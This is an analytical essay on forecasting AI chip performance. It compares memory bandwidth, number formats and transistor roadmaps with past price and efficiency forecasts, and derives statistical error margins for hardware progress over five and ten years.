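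The effect is greatest when a language model writes text for one user. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip reads every weight it needs from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. At 19.2 terabytes a second and half a byte per weight, Rubin receives 38.4 trillion weights a second and does 76.8 trillion operations with them, which is 0.2% of its peak speed. The operator can reuse each weight by serving many users together, but keeping the arithmetic units busy takes about 450 users at once, and each user's conversation needs its own memory. Nvidia acknowledges that memory limits token generation.

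Chipmakers have made the connection to memory wider and faster. HBM4, the stacked memory in both Rubin and the MI455X, has twice as many data lines per stack as the previous version. Nvidia first announced 13 terabytes a second for Rubin, then asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard and raised the figure to 22. Chu and colleagues expected early chips to reach only about 20, and Nvidia now lists 19.2 on its product page. Energy also constrains memory access. By Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, more than 170 times as much as multiplying two such numbers.

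Peak FLOP/s therefore overstates what users gain from a chip whose arithmetic has improved more than its memory, but it can also understate the gain. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from Blackwell, although peak 4-bit speed per watt rose by a factor of at most about two. The rest has to come from memory, networking, software and the choice of test. Nvidia is changing the measure while the trend continues, as in the revisions of Moore's law that Mollick described.

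### The transistors in current AI chips

Most AI accelerators in use in late 2026 have FinFETs, including Rubin, which TSMC makes on its "3 nm" process. The MI455X has both FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors. GamerTech's *AMD Instinct MI455X* reports that its compute dies use TSMC's "2 nm" gate-all-around process and the dies underneath use a "3 nm" one, so AMD pays for the most expensive transistors only where they help most. AMD's MI455X racks began shipping in early November 2026, about a year after TSMC started volume production on the "2 nm" process. The last ITRS's date of about 2021 was therefore some five years too early for AI accelerators.

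In 2025 Nvidia scheduled its Feynman architecture for 2028, and press reports have linked it to a gate-all-around process at TSMC.

So far, the new transistor makes little difference to peak speeds. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors to Rubin's 336 billion, its clock is nearly the same at 2.4 GHz, and its 4-bit peak is 15% higher. Efficiency may have improved more. Tom's Hardware gave an unofficial projection of about 1,700 watts for the MI455X, which would mean 56% more peak speed per watt than Rubin at its higher power setting and at least 22% more at the lower one. A better transistor could explain this, but so could many other differences between the two designs.

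### Whether the roadmap's record applies

The ITRS's record arguably matters little for AI. The roadmap projected the properties of transistors, but the largest gains in AI chips came from lower-precision numbers and matrix instructions, which its device tables did not cover. A 2012 forecast of AI chip performance based on the roadmap alone would have been far too low, even with the roadmap's optimistic gate lengths.

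The obvious objection is that these gains are one-off. Engineers could shrink transistors again and again for decades, and even so the gains from shrinking diminished. Each of the newer methods works only a few times. Dally seems to agree that they are limited in this way. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law* his remark that every new processor now needs fresh ingredients, whereas earlier engineers could rely on the physics of smaller transistors.

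Dally's own forecast suggests how much is left. In 2024 he expected about another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and moving data less. He credited the previous twelve years with a factor of 1,250, or 81% a year. At that pace, a factor of ten lasts

ln 10 / ln 1.81 = 3.9 years,

or until late 2028. Dally did not call it a ceiling, and he expected another 10- to 100-fold from more efficient models, which is progress in software. Nvidia's researchers have also built a tiny test chip that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt on a "5 nm" process, six times Rubin's figure. It achieved this at 0.46 volts with half of its inputs set to zero. The chip's clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 MHz, presumably with the slowest speed at the lowest voltage, so a product that efficient would need many times more silicon for the same speed.

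The reply is the stronger argument for forecasts that extend into the 2030s. From the A100 to Rubin, peak speed grew by a factor of 2.2 a year. If fewer bits and the remainder had contributed nothing, area, density and clock would have raised speed 10.5-fold over the six years, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Density and clock would have supplied 72% of that smaller gain, compared with 36% of the actual one. These two, the roadmap's subject, therefore become more important to AI hardware as the other sources run out, but density is growing more slowly.

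AI forecasts will not necessarily fail as the roadmap's did. The roadmap's committee extended a curve past a heat limit whose position was hard to judge, but the number of bits left to remove is easy to count. Forecasters do not know what engineers will find next. A careful list made in 2012 of the known ways to speed up a chip would have missed most of the next thousandfold gain, and a list made today could be just as incomplete.

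## How forecasts of AI chip performance have fared

Most forecasts of AI hardware extend the past growth of an overall measure, such as computing speed per dollar, rather than predict individual number formats or transistors. Forecasts of speed per dollar made since 2020 have been fairly accurate, most of them to within about a factor of two over five years. Forecasts of energy efficiency have been less accurate. Several of the early forecasts used 32-bit arithmetic, which chip designers have since neglected, and nearly all of these look far too optimistic in that format.

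### What a dollar has bought

Epoch AI estimated quarterly sales of 24 kinds of AI chip from early 2023 to the end of 2025, along with what buyers paid. It then divided the total performance by the total spending. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or doubled every 1.7 years. Nearly all of that growth came after mid-2024. Until then, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, and the rate was 6% a year. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell.

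Epoch measures performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each number, evidently using whichever format gives a chip the highest result. The GB300, the later version of Blackwell, is 1.5 times as fast as the earlier GB200 at 4 bits but no faster at 16. It took just over half of the spending in the last quarter, and if it is counted at its 16-bit speed, Epoch's data show growth of 40% a year, a doubling every two years.

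The number format has a much larger effect over a longer period. Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which cost about a fifth as much in constant dollars. The 16-bit and 32-bit rows below use speeds from Epoch AI's list of chips.

| Format | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each chip | 200× | 37× | 49% |
| 16-bit | 130× | 24× | 42% |
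| 32-bit, without matrix units | 8× | 1.5× | 5% |

A dollar spent on a GB300 in 2025 even bought about a quarter less 32-bit speed than a dollar spent on an H100.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law" for mixing formats in this way, and finds that doing so nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The law is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years. That rate implies a 48-fold gain between the A100 of 2020 and Rubin in 2026. The actual gain was 112-fold if the switch from 16 to 4 bits is counted, which makes the law's figure far too low, and 12.8-fold if it is not, which makes the figure almost four times too high.

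The choice of price matters too. This table keeps the format at 16 bits and adjusts for inflation.

| Comparison | Prices used | Gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to GB300, 2020–2025 | Paid for the chip | 2.9× | 23% |
| A100 server to AMD's Helios rack, 2020–2026 | Listed or reported for the whole system | about 7× | 39% |
| All chips sold, 2023–2025 | Paid for the chip | – | 40% |

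The first two rows differ mainly because of the A100. Nvidia's launch price for an A100 server works out at $25,000 per chip, but Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers paid about half as much for the chip alone. The higher starting price makes later progress look faster. The third row covers less than three years and depends heavily on a single change of generation. It also uses rough procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's own chips, which are lower than the prices an outside buyer would pay. Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated that the cost-effectiveness of leading chips improves by 30% a year, which lies between these estimates.

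### The price forecasts scored

Each score in the next table is the five-year gain a forecast implies divided by an actual five-year gain, so a score above 1 means the forecast was too optimistic. The actual gain is 2.9 times in the first score column (A100 to GB300), 5.4 times in the second (all chips sold, at 16 bits) and 7.3 times in the third (all chips sold, in each chip's best format).

| Forecast or trend | Implied five-year gain | A100 to GB300 | All chips, 16-bit | All chips, best format |
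|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4.0× | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| AI Impacts, 2020, 32-bit | 2.0× | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AI Impacts, 2020, 16-bit | 3.2× | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| AI Impacts, 2020, 16-bit combined operations | 10× | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Epoch, 2022 | 4.1× | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3× | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Epoch, 2023 | 5.2× | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Ajeya Cotra's forecast has had the most influence. In 2020, at the foundation Open Philanthropy, she estimated when companies would be able to afford the computation needed to train an AI that transforms the economy. For this estimate, she assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, which was faster than in the preceding decade but slower than in the period before that. She also expected a one-off gain from chips specialised for neural networks, including a factor of about 2 from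 moving to 8-bit numbers, and allowed for unknown technologies further ahead.

Cotra did not use the industry's roadmaps. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her as admitting that she had "neither read any of this literature nor interviewed any hardware experts". She considered her hardware price forecasts the part of her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found her close on both hardware prices and willingness to spend. Her large error was in how fast algorithms would improve. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had disputed her estimates of prices, spending and algorithms, noting that she had spent relatively little time on them.

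AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) examined 13 years of graphics processors and found that the price of computation would take about 17 years to fall tenfold for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. AI chips mostly do the last kind. For a forecaster in 2020, the choice among these three rates therefore mattered more than any error in fitting the data.

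In 2022, Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of 32-bit speed per dollar. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Epoch said in a footnote that the work was not a projection, though the doubling time is an obvious number to extrapolate. For 26 processors used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but Epoch distrusted this figure because laboratories might simply have started buying better chips. The 2.07-year figure is nevertheless closer to the improvement in 16-bit speed per dollar that buyers got from 2023 to 2025.

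Gaming cards, which made up much of that dataset, allow a test in the original 32-bit format. Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 could do 36 trillion 32-bit operations a second for a list price of $1,499, and the RTX 5090 of January 2025 could do 105 trillion for $1,999. Speed per dollar rose 2.2-fold, or about 2.7-fold after inflation, while the trend implied 3.4-fold, which gives a score of 1.3 to 1.5. At list prices, all of the gain had come by 2022, when Nvidia released the RTX 4090 with the same speed per dollar as the 5090.

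In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, answered a question on hardware prices. Their median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that the number of operations a dollar buys will double every 4.1 years. They expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ operations by the end of 2024, and the top of their 90% interval was 1.5 × 10¹⁸. By 2023, as Hadshar notes, the best value on the market was already above that interval. Some teams had started from outdated prices, and one had cited the IRDS chapter *More Moore* when arguing that prices would fall slowly. The 4.1-year doubling time is an average over 26 years, so the superforecasters may have expected faster progress at first, and their long-run rate is still untested.

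### Rented or bought, peak or achieved

A forecast can get growth right and still start from the wrong level. Cotra's starting point was Nvidia's V100, which rented for about $1 an hour and had a peak of 120 trillion 16-bit operations a second. She assumed that programs would achieve a third of the peak:

1.2 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 × 1/3 = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

She rounded this to 10¹⁷, which grows to 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025. In 2022 she raised the 2025 figure almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, without changing the growth rate. She raised it because the newer A100 chip was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and programs had begun to achieve about half of peak performance.

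Either figure can be defended, depending on whether the chips are rented or bought. In 2025 smaller cloud companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. At a third of its peak speed, a rented H100 did 4 to 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so the original forecast was nearly exact for renters. A company that bought an H100 for $26,000 and ran it for three years at half its peak speed got 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, and with a GB200 it got 3.2 × 10¹⁸. For buyers, the original forecast was far too low, and the revised one was 1.2 to 2.1 times the actual figure, even before counting the cost of servers and electricity. For 2026 the revised forecast is 5.0 × 10¹⁸, while AMD's Helios racks, at their reported price and with servers included, give about 3.3 × 10¹⁸.

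The share of peak speed that programs achieve is a large source of error by itself. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts it at 20% to 70% for training neural networks. The top of that range is 3.5 times the bottom, and performance per dollar takes almost four years to improve that much at 40% a year. Someone who compares a forecast of achieved operations with a measurement of peak operations can therefore be wrong by several years without making any mistake about chips.

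### A ceiling based on transistor size

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made the forecast that most resembles the ITRS, because it starts from the transistor. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) used 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that two features explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of 32-bit speed. One was the number of cores, the small arithmetic units on the chip, and the other was the process size:

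log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm).

The forecasters extended the trends in process size and number of cores until each reached a limit. They drew the limit on process size at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres, and limited the number of cores by setting a minimum number of transistors per core. Across 1,000 simulations, the first limit arrived around 2030 and the second around 2033. Speed stopped rising between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

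These limits come from papers on individual devices, not from the IRDS. The papers report, for example, a prototype with a fin 0.7 nanometres wide and an estimate that silicon gates cannot be shorter than about 3 nanometres. The post mentions the 2022 IRDS roadmap's expectation that shrinking would level off around 2028, but only as background.

The trouble is that the model uses the node name as its process size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that this was a made-up measure and checked it against the smallest dimension of real transistors. The two had been correlated in the past, although the data included few FinFETs. Since then TSMC has begun producing chips it calls "2 nm", close to the model's median limit, and imec's plan runs to "0.3 nm", well below the absolute minimum. Gate lengths, however, have stayed near 18 nanometres. Node names could therefore reach the model's first limit on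 schedule without transistors having reached a physical limit.

The equation still works reasonably well. For Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which has 20,480 cores and is made on a "4 nm" process, the equation gives 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, and the true figure is 8 × 10¹³. The bottom of the forecast range was too low, since AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2023 and the Chinese company Biren had listed 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for a chip in 2022. Nobody can check the top of the range or the forecast dates until the 2030s. Even then the result may mean little, because 32-bit speed could level off for reasons unrelated to transistors if designers no longer want more of it. Nvidia already gave Blackwell Ultra slightly less 32-bit speed than the GB200.

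The post also misstates the limit on operations per dollar, which would mislead anyone who used it to forecast costs. It gives the limit as 10²² to 10²³, assuming a chip lasts three years. A chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second does about that many operations in three years, so the figure is right only if the chip costs one dollar. For a $10,000 chip, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, and the best chips are already within that range at 16-bit precision.

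### Speed, memory and energy since 2022

*Trends in machine learning hardware* studied 47 chips used in notable AI experiments, along with the larger set of graphics processors. It measured past trends in several features, so we can see which continued. The table extends these trends four years from the 2022 H100 and compares the results with Rubin. The speed and energy trends are for 32-bit numbers, but Epoch's later data give almost the same growth in speed at 16 bits, 36% a year.

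| Feature | Doubling time in 2023 | Implied gain | H100 to Rubin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 2.3 years | 3.3× | 4.0× | 0.8 |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 2.0× | 3.6× | 0.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 years | 2.0× | 5.8× | 0.3 |
| Speed per watt, 16-bit | 3.0 years | 2.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.6–2.0 |

Memory bandwidth far exceeded its 2023 trend. Epoch had warned that memory would remain a bottleneck "without accelerated progress", and progress did accelerate once AI companies were willing to pay for faster memory. The trend was based mostly on chips whose buyers had less need for faster memory.

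Forecasts of speed per watt did worse, and the range in the table reflects Rubin's two power settings. A later estimate fits even less well. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* listed the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt and Meta's MTIA chip at 2.1 trillion. Growth of 40% a year from the H100 would have given 5.4 trillion by 2026. Rubin reaches 1.7 to 2.2 trillion, so the trend is 2.4 to 3.1 times too high. If each chip uses its lowest-precision format, 8 bits on the H100 and 4 on Rubin, efficiency rose at least 5.4-fold and beat the trend. This is the closest parallel to the roadmap's failure with clock speed, because heat is again the constraint, although the move to lower-precision formats has so far hidden it.

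The physical limit on efficiency is much further away. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated it in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) by adding up the least energy a chip needs for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. CMOS is the standard technology for making chips. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the processors of the time. Rubin does about 1.5 × 10¹³ per joule, roughly a three-hundredth of that limit. Even if efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing the gap would take 17 years, so the estimate is not useful as a forecast for this decade, and it remains untested.

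Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has the world's AI computing power growing 2.25-fold a year until December 2027, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and the rest from making more of them. Between the first large sales of the GB200 in late 2024 and those of Rubin in the third quarter of 2026, 16-bit speed rose 1.6-fold. Dean's rate for better chips gives 1.7-fold over the same period, a score of 1.06. Speed at 4 bits rose 3.5-fold, twice the forecast. Both chips contain about the same area of silicon, so measuring speed per chip or per unit of area gives nearly the same result. One change of generation is too little to establish a growth rate, though, and the forecast has another year to run.

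### Dettmers's case that the gains are nearly over

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in December 2025 that graphics processors would soon stop improving meaningfully. His work had helped show that neural networks can run on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so he was well placed to judge how much further numerical precision could be reduced. In the blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that performance per cost had peaked around 2018 and that later improvements came from one-off features: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, faster memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected the last gains to come from better design of whole racks and to run out in 2026 or 2027.

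The claim about 2018 is close to the truth for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but wrong for the arithmetic that AI uses. By Epoch's prices, a dollar spent on a GB200 buys nearly three times as much 16-bit speed as a dollar spent on an A100, and both chips came out after 2018.

His account of the mechanism has more support. At 16 bits, the GB300 offers 12% less speed per dollar than the GB200, because its price rose with no gain in speed. Energy efficiency at 16 bits also stalled. A GB200 chip, which draws up to 1,200 watts, does about 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, within the range for Rubin two years later. Nearly all of Rubin's efficiency gains came from arithmetic at 8 bits or fewer. AMD's MI455X is better evidence against him. Even when its price includes its share of the rack, it offers about 17% more 16-bit speed per dollar than a GB300 chip priced on its own.

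Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and Together AI, answered Dettmers the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He noted that some recent large training runs had achieved only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, while earlier ones had reached 50%. He also noted that the models then available had been trained on older chips, so the effect of the large Blackwell clusters was still to come. Both points concern how much AI can still gain from hardware, not whether the hardware itself is running out of improvements. Going from 20% to 50% would also be a one-time gain of 2.5 times.

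Dettmers's forecast can soon be tested against Nvidia's and AMD's chips of 2027 and 2028. If they give no more 16-bit speed per dollar or per watt than the chips of 2026, he will have been right about the hardware. Rubin's 3.5-fold gain at 4 bits doesn't show that he was wrong, because he had already counted 4-bit numbers among the last improvements.

### Nvidia's schedule as a roadmap

No industry body publishes targets for AI chips, but Nvidia announces its own products up to three years ahead, and suppliers and customers plan around the dates.

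| Announced | Product | Due | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Kepler | 2011 | 2012 |
| September 2010 | Maxwell | 2013 | 2014 |
| October 2023 | Blackwell | 2024 | Late 2024 |
| October 2023 | Blackwell's successor | 2025 | 2026, as Rubin |
| June 2024 | Rubin | 2026 | 2026 |
| March 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| March 2025 | Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | – |
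| March 2025 | Feynman | 2028 | – |

Three of the six dates that have passed were right and three were a year early. Blackwell only just met its date because Nvidia had to correct a design flaw, but Epoch estimates sales of $7.7 billion for the last quarter of 2024. The ITRS missed by more, but its forecasts were harder to make because they depended on what rival companies would do many years later, while Nvidia is describing chips that its engineers are already designing.

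The specifications have been less reliable than the dates, with some too high and others too low. Rubin reaches the 4-bit speed that Nvidia announced in March 2025 only when it can skip zeros. Otherwise, the forecast's score is 1.4. Rubin's memory is about 50% faster than first announced, which gives a score of 0.7. Nvidia changed the memory after learning what AMD planned to offer, so competition altered this schedule as it had the ITRS's.

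An older forecast missed by much more. At its 2010 conference, Nvidia presented a roadmap of 64-bit operations per second per watt, a measure that mattered to scientists, and projected roughly 15 billion for Maxwell. Maxwell arrived a year late with less than 1 billion, because Nvidia had decided to leave out most of the 64-bit hardware. The P100 passed the target in 2016, so the technology was only three years late, but a customer who had relied on the roadmap would have overestimated Maxwell's 64-bit efficiency by a factor of more than 15. Anyone who now extends Nvidia's figures for a number format could make the same mistake if Nvidia drops that format.

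Nvidia's schedule also omits prices, which forecasters of AI need most. In 2025, Nvidia planned for Rubin Ultra to double the speed of each package in a year by using four large dies instead of two. Larger packages improve performance per dollar much less, so the announcement is almost no help in predicting how much more computing a fixed budget will buy in 2027.

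## How wide the error margin should be, and how far it moves AI forecasts

There is no published schedule of future AI hardware prices, so anyone forecasting what a dollar of AI hardware will buy in 2031 or 2036 has to extend a past trend and add an error margin. The ITRS's record is one guide to that margin. Another is a group of studies that forecast the costs of dozens of technologies from past dates and measured how far the forecasts missed. The margin matters for AI forecasts only to the extent that AI's progress comes from better hardware, and recent evidence suggests that hardware's share is small.

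### Forecasting 53 technologies from past dates

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from milk to DRAM, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treated the logarithm of each cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock, whose standard deviation K is the technology's volatility. Each shock in a random walk is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest known cost and adds the average change for each year ahead. Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the logarithms of cost and treat departures from it as temporary. The ITRS also didn't follow the random-walk method in 2007, when it continued its old curve for gate length instead of starting from the gates then in production.

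Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has estimated the drift from only m past yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

In the second bracket, τ comes from new shocks and τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the history. The first factor accounts for the need to estimate K as well, and is close to 1 unless the history is short.

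Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula by hindcasting: they pretended to stand at a past date, used only the six years of data before it, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The reason seems to be that shocks come in runs, so that an unusually good year tends to precede another. With a parameter θ that links each shock to the one before, the squared error becomes

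K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)],

and a value of θ = 0.63 reproduced the observed errors well.

The test somewhat overstates how well extrapolation works, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each one's whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. Even among the 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond about 11 years, though data at that range are limited.

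An earlier study by Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) used nearly the same data to compare several forecasting rules. The generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, performed about as well as Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the study's finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year. Counting only that growth, the error after ten years would be (0.025 × 10)² = 0.06, or about 6%. This margin is far too narrow for chips because it leaves out any initial error and averages over technologies that mostly change slowly. In Farmer and Lafond's version of the data, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware.

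Although production of AI chips is growing very fast, a forecaster learns little from finding that Wright's law and Moore's law agree on the chips' future price. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, found that Wright's law predicts only slightly better than Moore's law and that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### A five-year and a ten-year range for AI chips

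To apply the formula to AI hardware, we need a trend, a volatility and a length of history. The trend here is Epoch AI's 30% a year for the cost-effectiveness of leading chips. Nobody has a long yearly series for the volatility. Farmer and Lafond found, however, that technologies which improve faster are also more erratic, with

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement (in logarithms).

An improvement of 30% a year is 0.26 in natural logarithms, which gives K = 0.22. The measured values are 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM. Chips with 16-bit arithmetic for neural networks go back to about 2016, so m is 10.

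For a forecast five years ahead, the square bracket in the formula comes to 17.7, so the standard deviation is 0.22 × √(17.7/1.40) = 0.78. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.78) = 3.6 in either direction. For ten years ahead, the factor is 8.6.

| Horizon | Central forecast | 50% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7× | 2.2× to 6.3× | 1.0× to 13× |
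| 10 years | 14× | 5.7× to 33× | 1.6× to 120× |

At the bottom of the five-year range, a dollar would buy hardly more in 2031 than it does now. Using thirty years of history instead of ten would reduce the ten-year error factor only from 8.6 to 5.9, because most of the remaining error comes from future shocks.

The published forecasts support these ranges, wide as they are. About half of the five-year scores in the previous section lie within a factor of 1.7, the width of the 50% range, and all but one lie within a factor of 3.6. The match is partly luck, since there are only seven forecasts, each scored against three measures of much the same period.

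The volatility might even be too low. Performance per dollar of the AI chips sold grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year. With K at 0.22, growth in two successive years would differ by that much only about one time in twenty. But AI chips improve in jumps, with each new generation, and some of this unevenness averages out over a decade.

The range also leaves out disagreement about the current trend. Estimates of recent growth in 16-bit speed per dollar vary from 23% to 40% a year, depending on how it is measured, and over ten years that difference compounds to more than a factor of three.

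### Setting the roadmap's misses beside the range

The ITRS's speed figures make a fair comparison because its target for transistors was an extrapolation of the historical rate. The next table gives the 2003 edition's growth rates for the ten years to 2013 and the error the formula would have allowed, under the same assumptions about volatility and history. Farmer and Lafond fitted that volatility rule to costs, so it may not hold for speeds.

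| Quantity | Projected growth | Too high by | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor speed | 4.8× | 1.4× | 3.9× |
| Clock speed | 7.7× | 5.8× | 5.5× |

The error in transistor speed was unremarkable, but the error in clock speed fell just outside a range that should hold 90% of the time.

On a logarithmic scale, transistors achieved 78% of their projected growth and clock speeds achieved 14%. If the price-performance of AI hardware fell short of its 30% annual trend by the same proportions, it would improve 7.7-fold or 1.4-fold over ten years, compared with 14-fold in the central forecast. The 7.7-fold gain is well inside the 50% range. The 1.4-fold gain is just below the 90% range, and the formula gives a probability of about 4% to a gain that small or smaller.

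A forecaster who uses the statistical margin has therefore already allowed for an error like the one in transistor speed, and has given a small probability to something like the clock-speed stall. The roadmap's record suggests that 4% is too low and that the downside deserves more weight than the upside, but this evidence is weak because it comes from so few independent events.

The four editions that projected a 13-nanometre gate for 2013 look like four failed forecasts, but the committee made the forecast once and copied it three times. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

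n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the answer is 1.2, and with identical figures it is exactly 1. Adding other quantities helps less than one would hope, because the misses in gate length and clock speed had heat and leakage as common causes. Four independent errors would all fall on the same side by luck one time in eight, but a single error always falls on one side, so the roadmap's consistent optimism about speed in the 2000s says little about the next forecast.

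Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also overlap, as many cover the same years of the same technology. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated artificial copies of their whole data set, thousands of times for some tests, to see how much the results would vary by chance, but nobody can do the same for a single committee.

### When the trend itself changes

The random walk assumes that past drift and volatility will continue. Farmer and Lafond point out that their data contain several clear breaks in trend, and that the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. The margin is therefore about right on average across many technologies, but it gives little protection to someone forecasting a single technology that is about to hit a limit.

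The method understates the risk of a large miss even more when the past was smooth. If a quantity has risen so steadily that its measured volatility is only 0.05, ten years of history give a 90% margin of a factor of 1.6 for a ten-year forecast. A miss as large as the one in clock speed would then be almost six standard deviations out, which the method treats as practically impossible. The calculation uses no information about why the quantity has been rising, whereas the roadmap's own power limit was enough to show that clock speed would stall.

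One remedy is to manually add the possibility of a break in the trend. If a forecaster gives a 10% probability to a stall as severe as the one in clock speed, starting now, the chance that price-performance will improve less than 1.6-fold over ten years rises from 5% to about 10%. The forecaster must base the 10% on a judgement about heat, memory and number formats, because it can't be derived from any database of past costs.

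Trends can also break upward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted later data. On three of the four, a single straight line predicted less well than a pair of lines, one for ordinary language models and one two to three times as steep for the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks with tight limits on attempts and tools, showed no change.

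Breaks in a trend are hard to recognise soon after they happen. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a detector and tested it on simulated data. When ability began to improve twice as fast, the detector usually detected the change within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on data with no acceleration. The ITRS committee made the opposite error and was slow to act on the stall in clock speed.

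### Hardware's share of AI progress

The growth of AI has other sources besides chips, and forecasters often combine them in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a new training method needs half the operations, effective compute doubles. Because the factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add.

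Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports that rate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. It amounts to 5.3-fold growth a year for the first two factors together. If hardware contributes 30% a year, the remainder is 4.1-fold a year. Most of that is presumably higher spending, but it also includes longer training runs and better use of each chip.

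The third factor is the least certain. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained in a uniform way at several sizes, to find how much ability extra computation buys. On average, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. At the frontier, ability at constant computation rose by 0.297 units a year, so the computation needed for a given level fell each year by a factor of

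e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The range around that figure runs from 1 (no progress) to 50, mainly because the LLaMA families give different results, 4-fold for the second and 20-fold for the third.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in an experiment with small models. They trained models with public recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold, a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han caution that work on model design still mattered, mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show.

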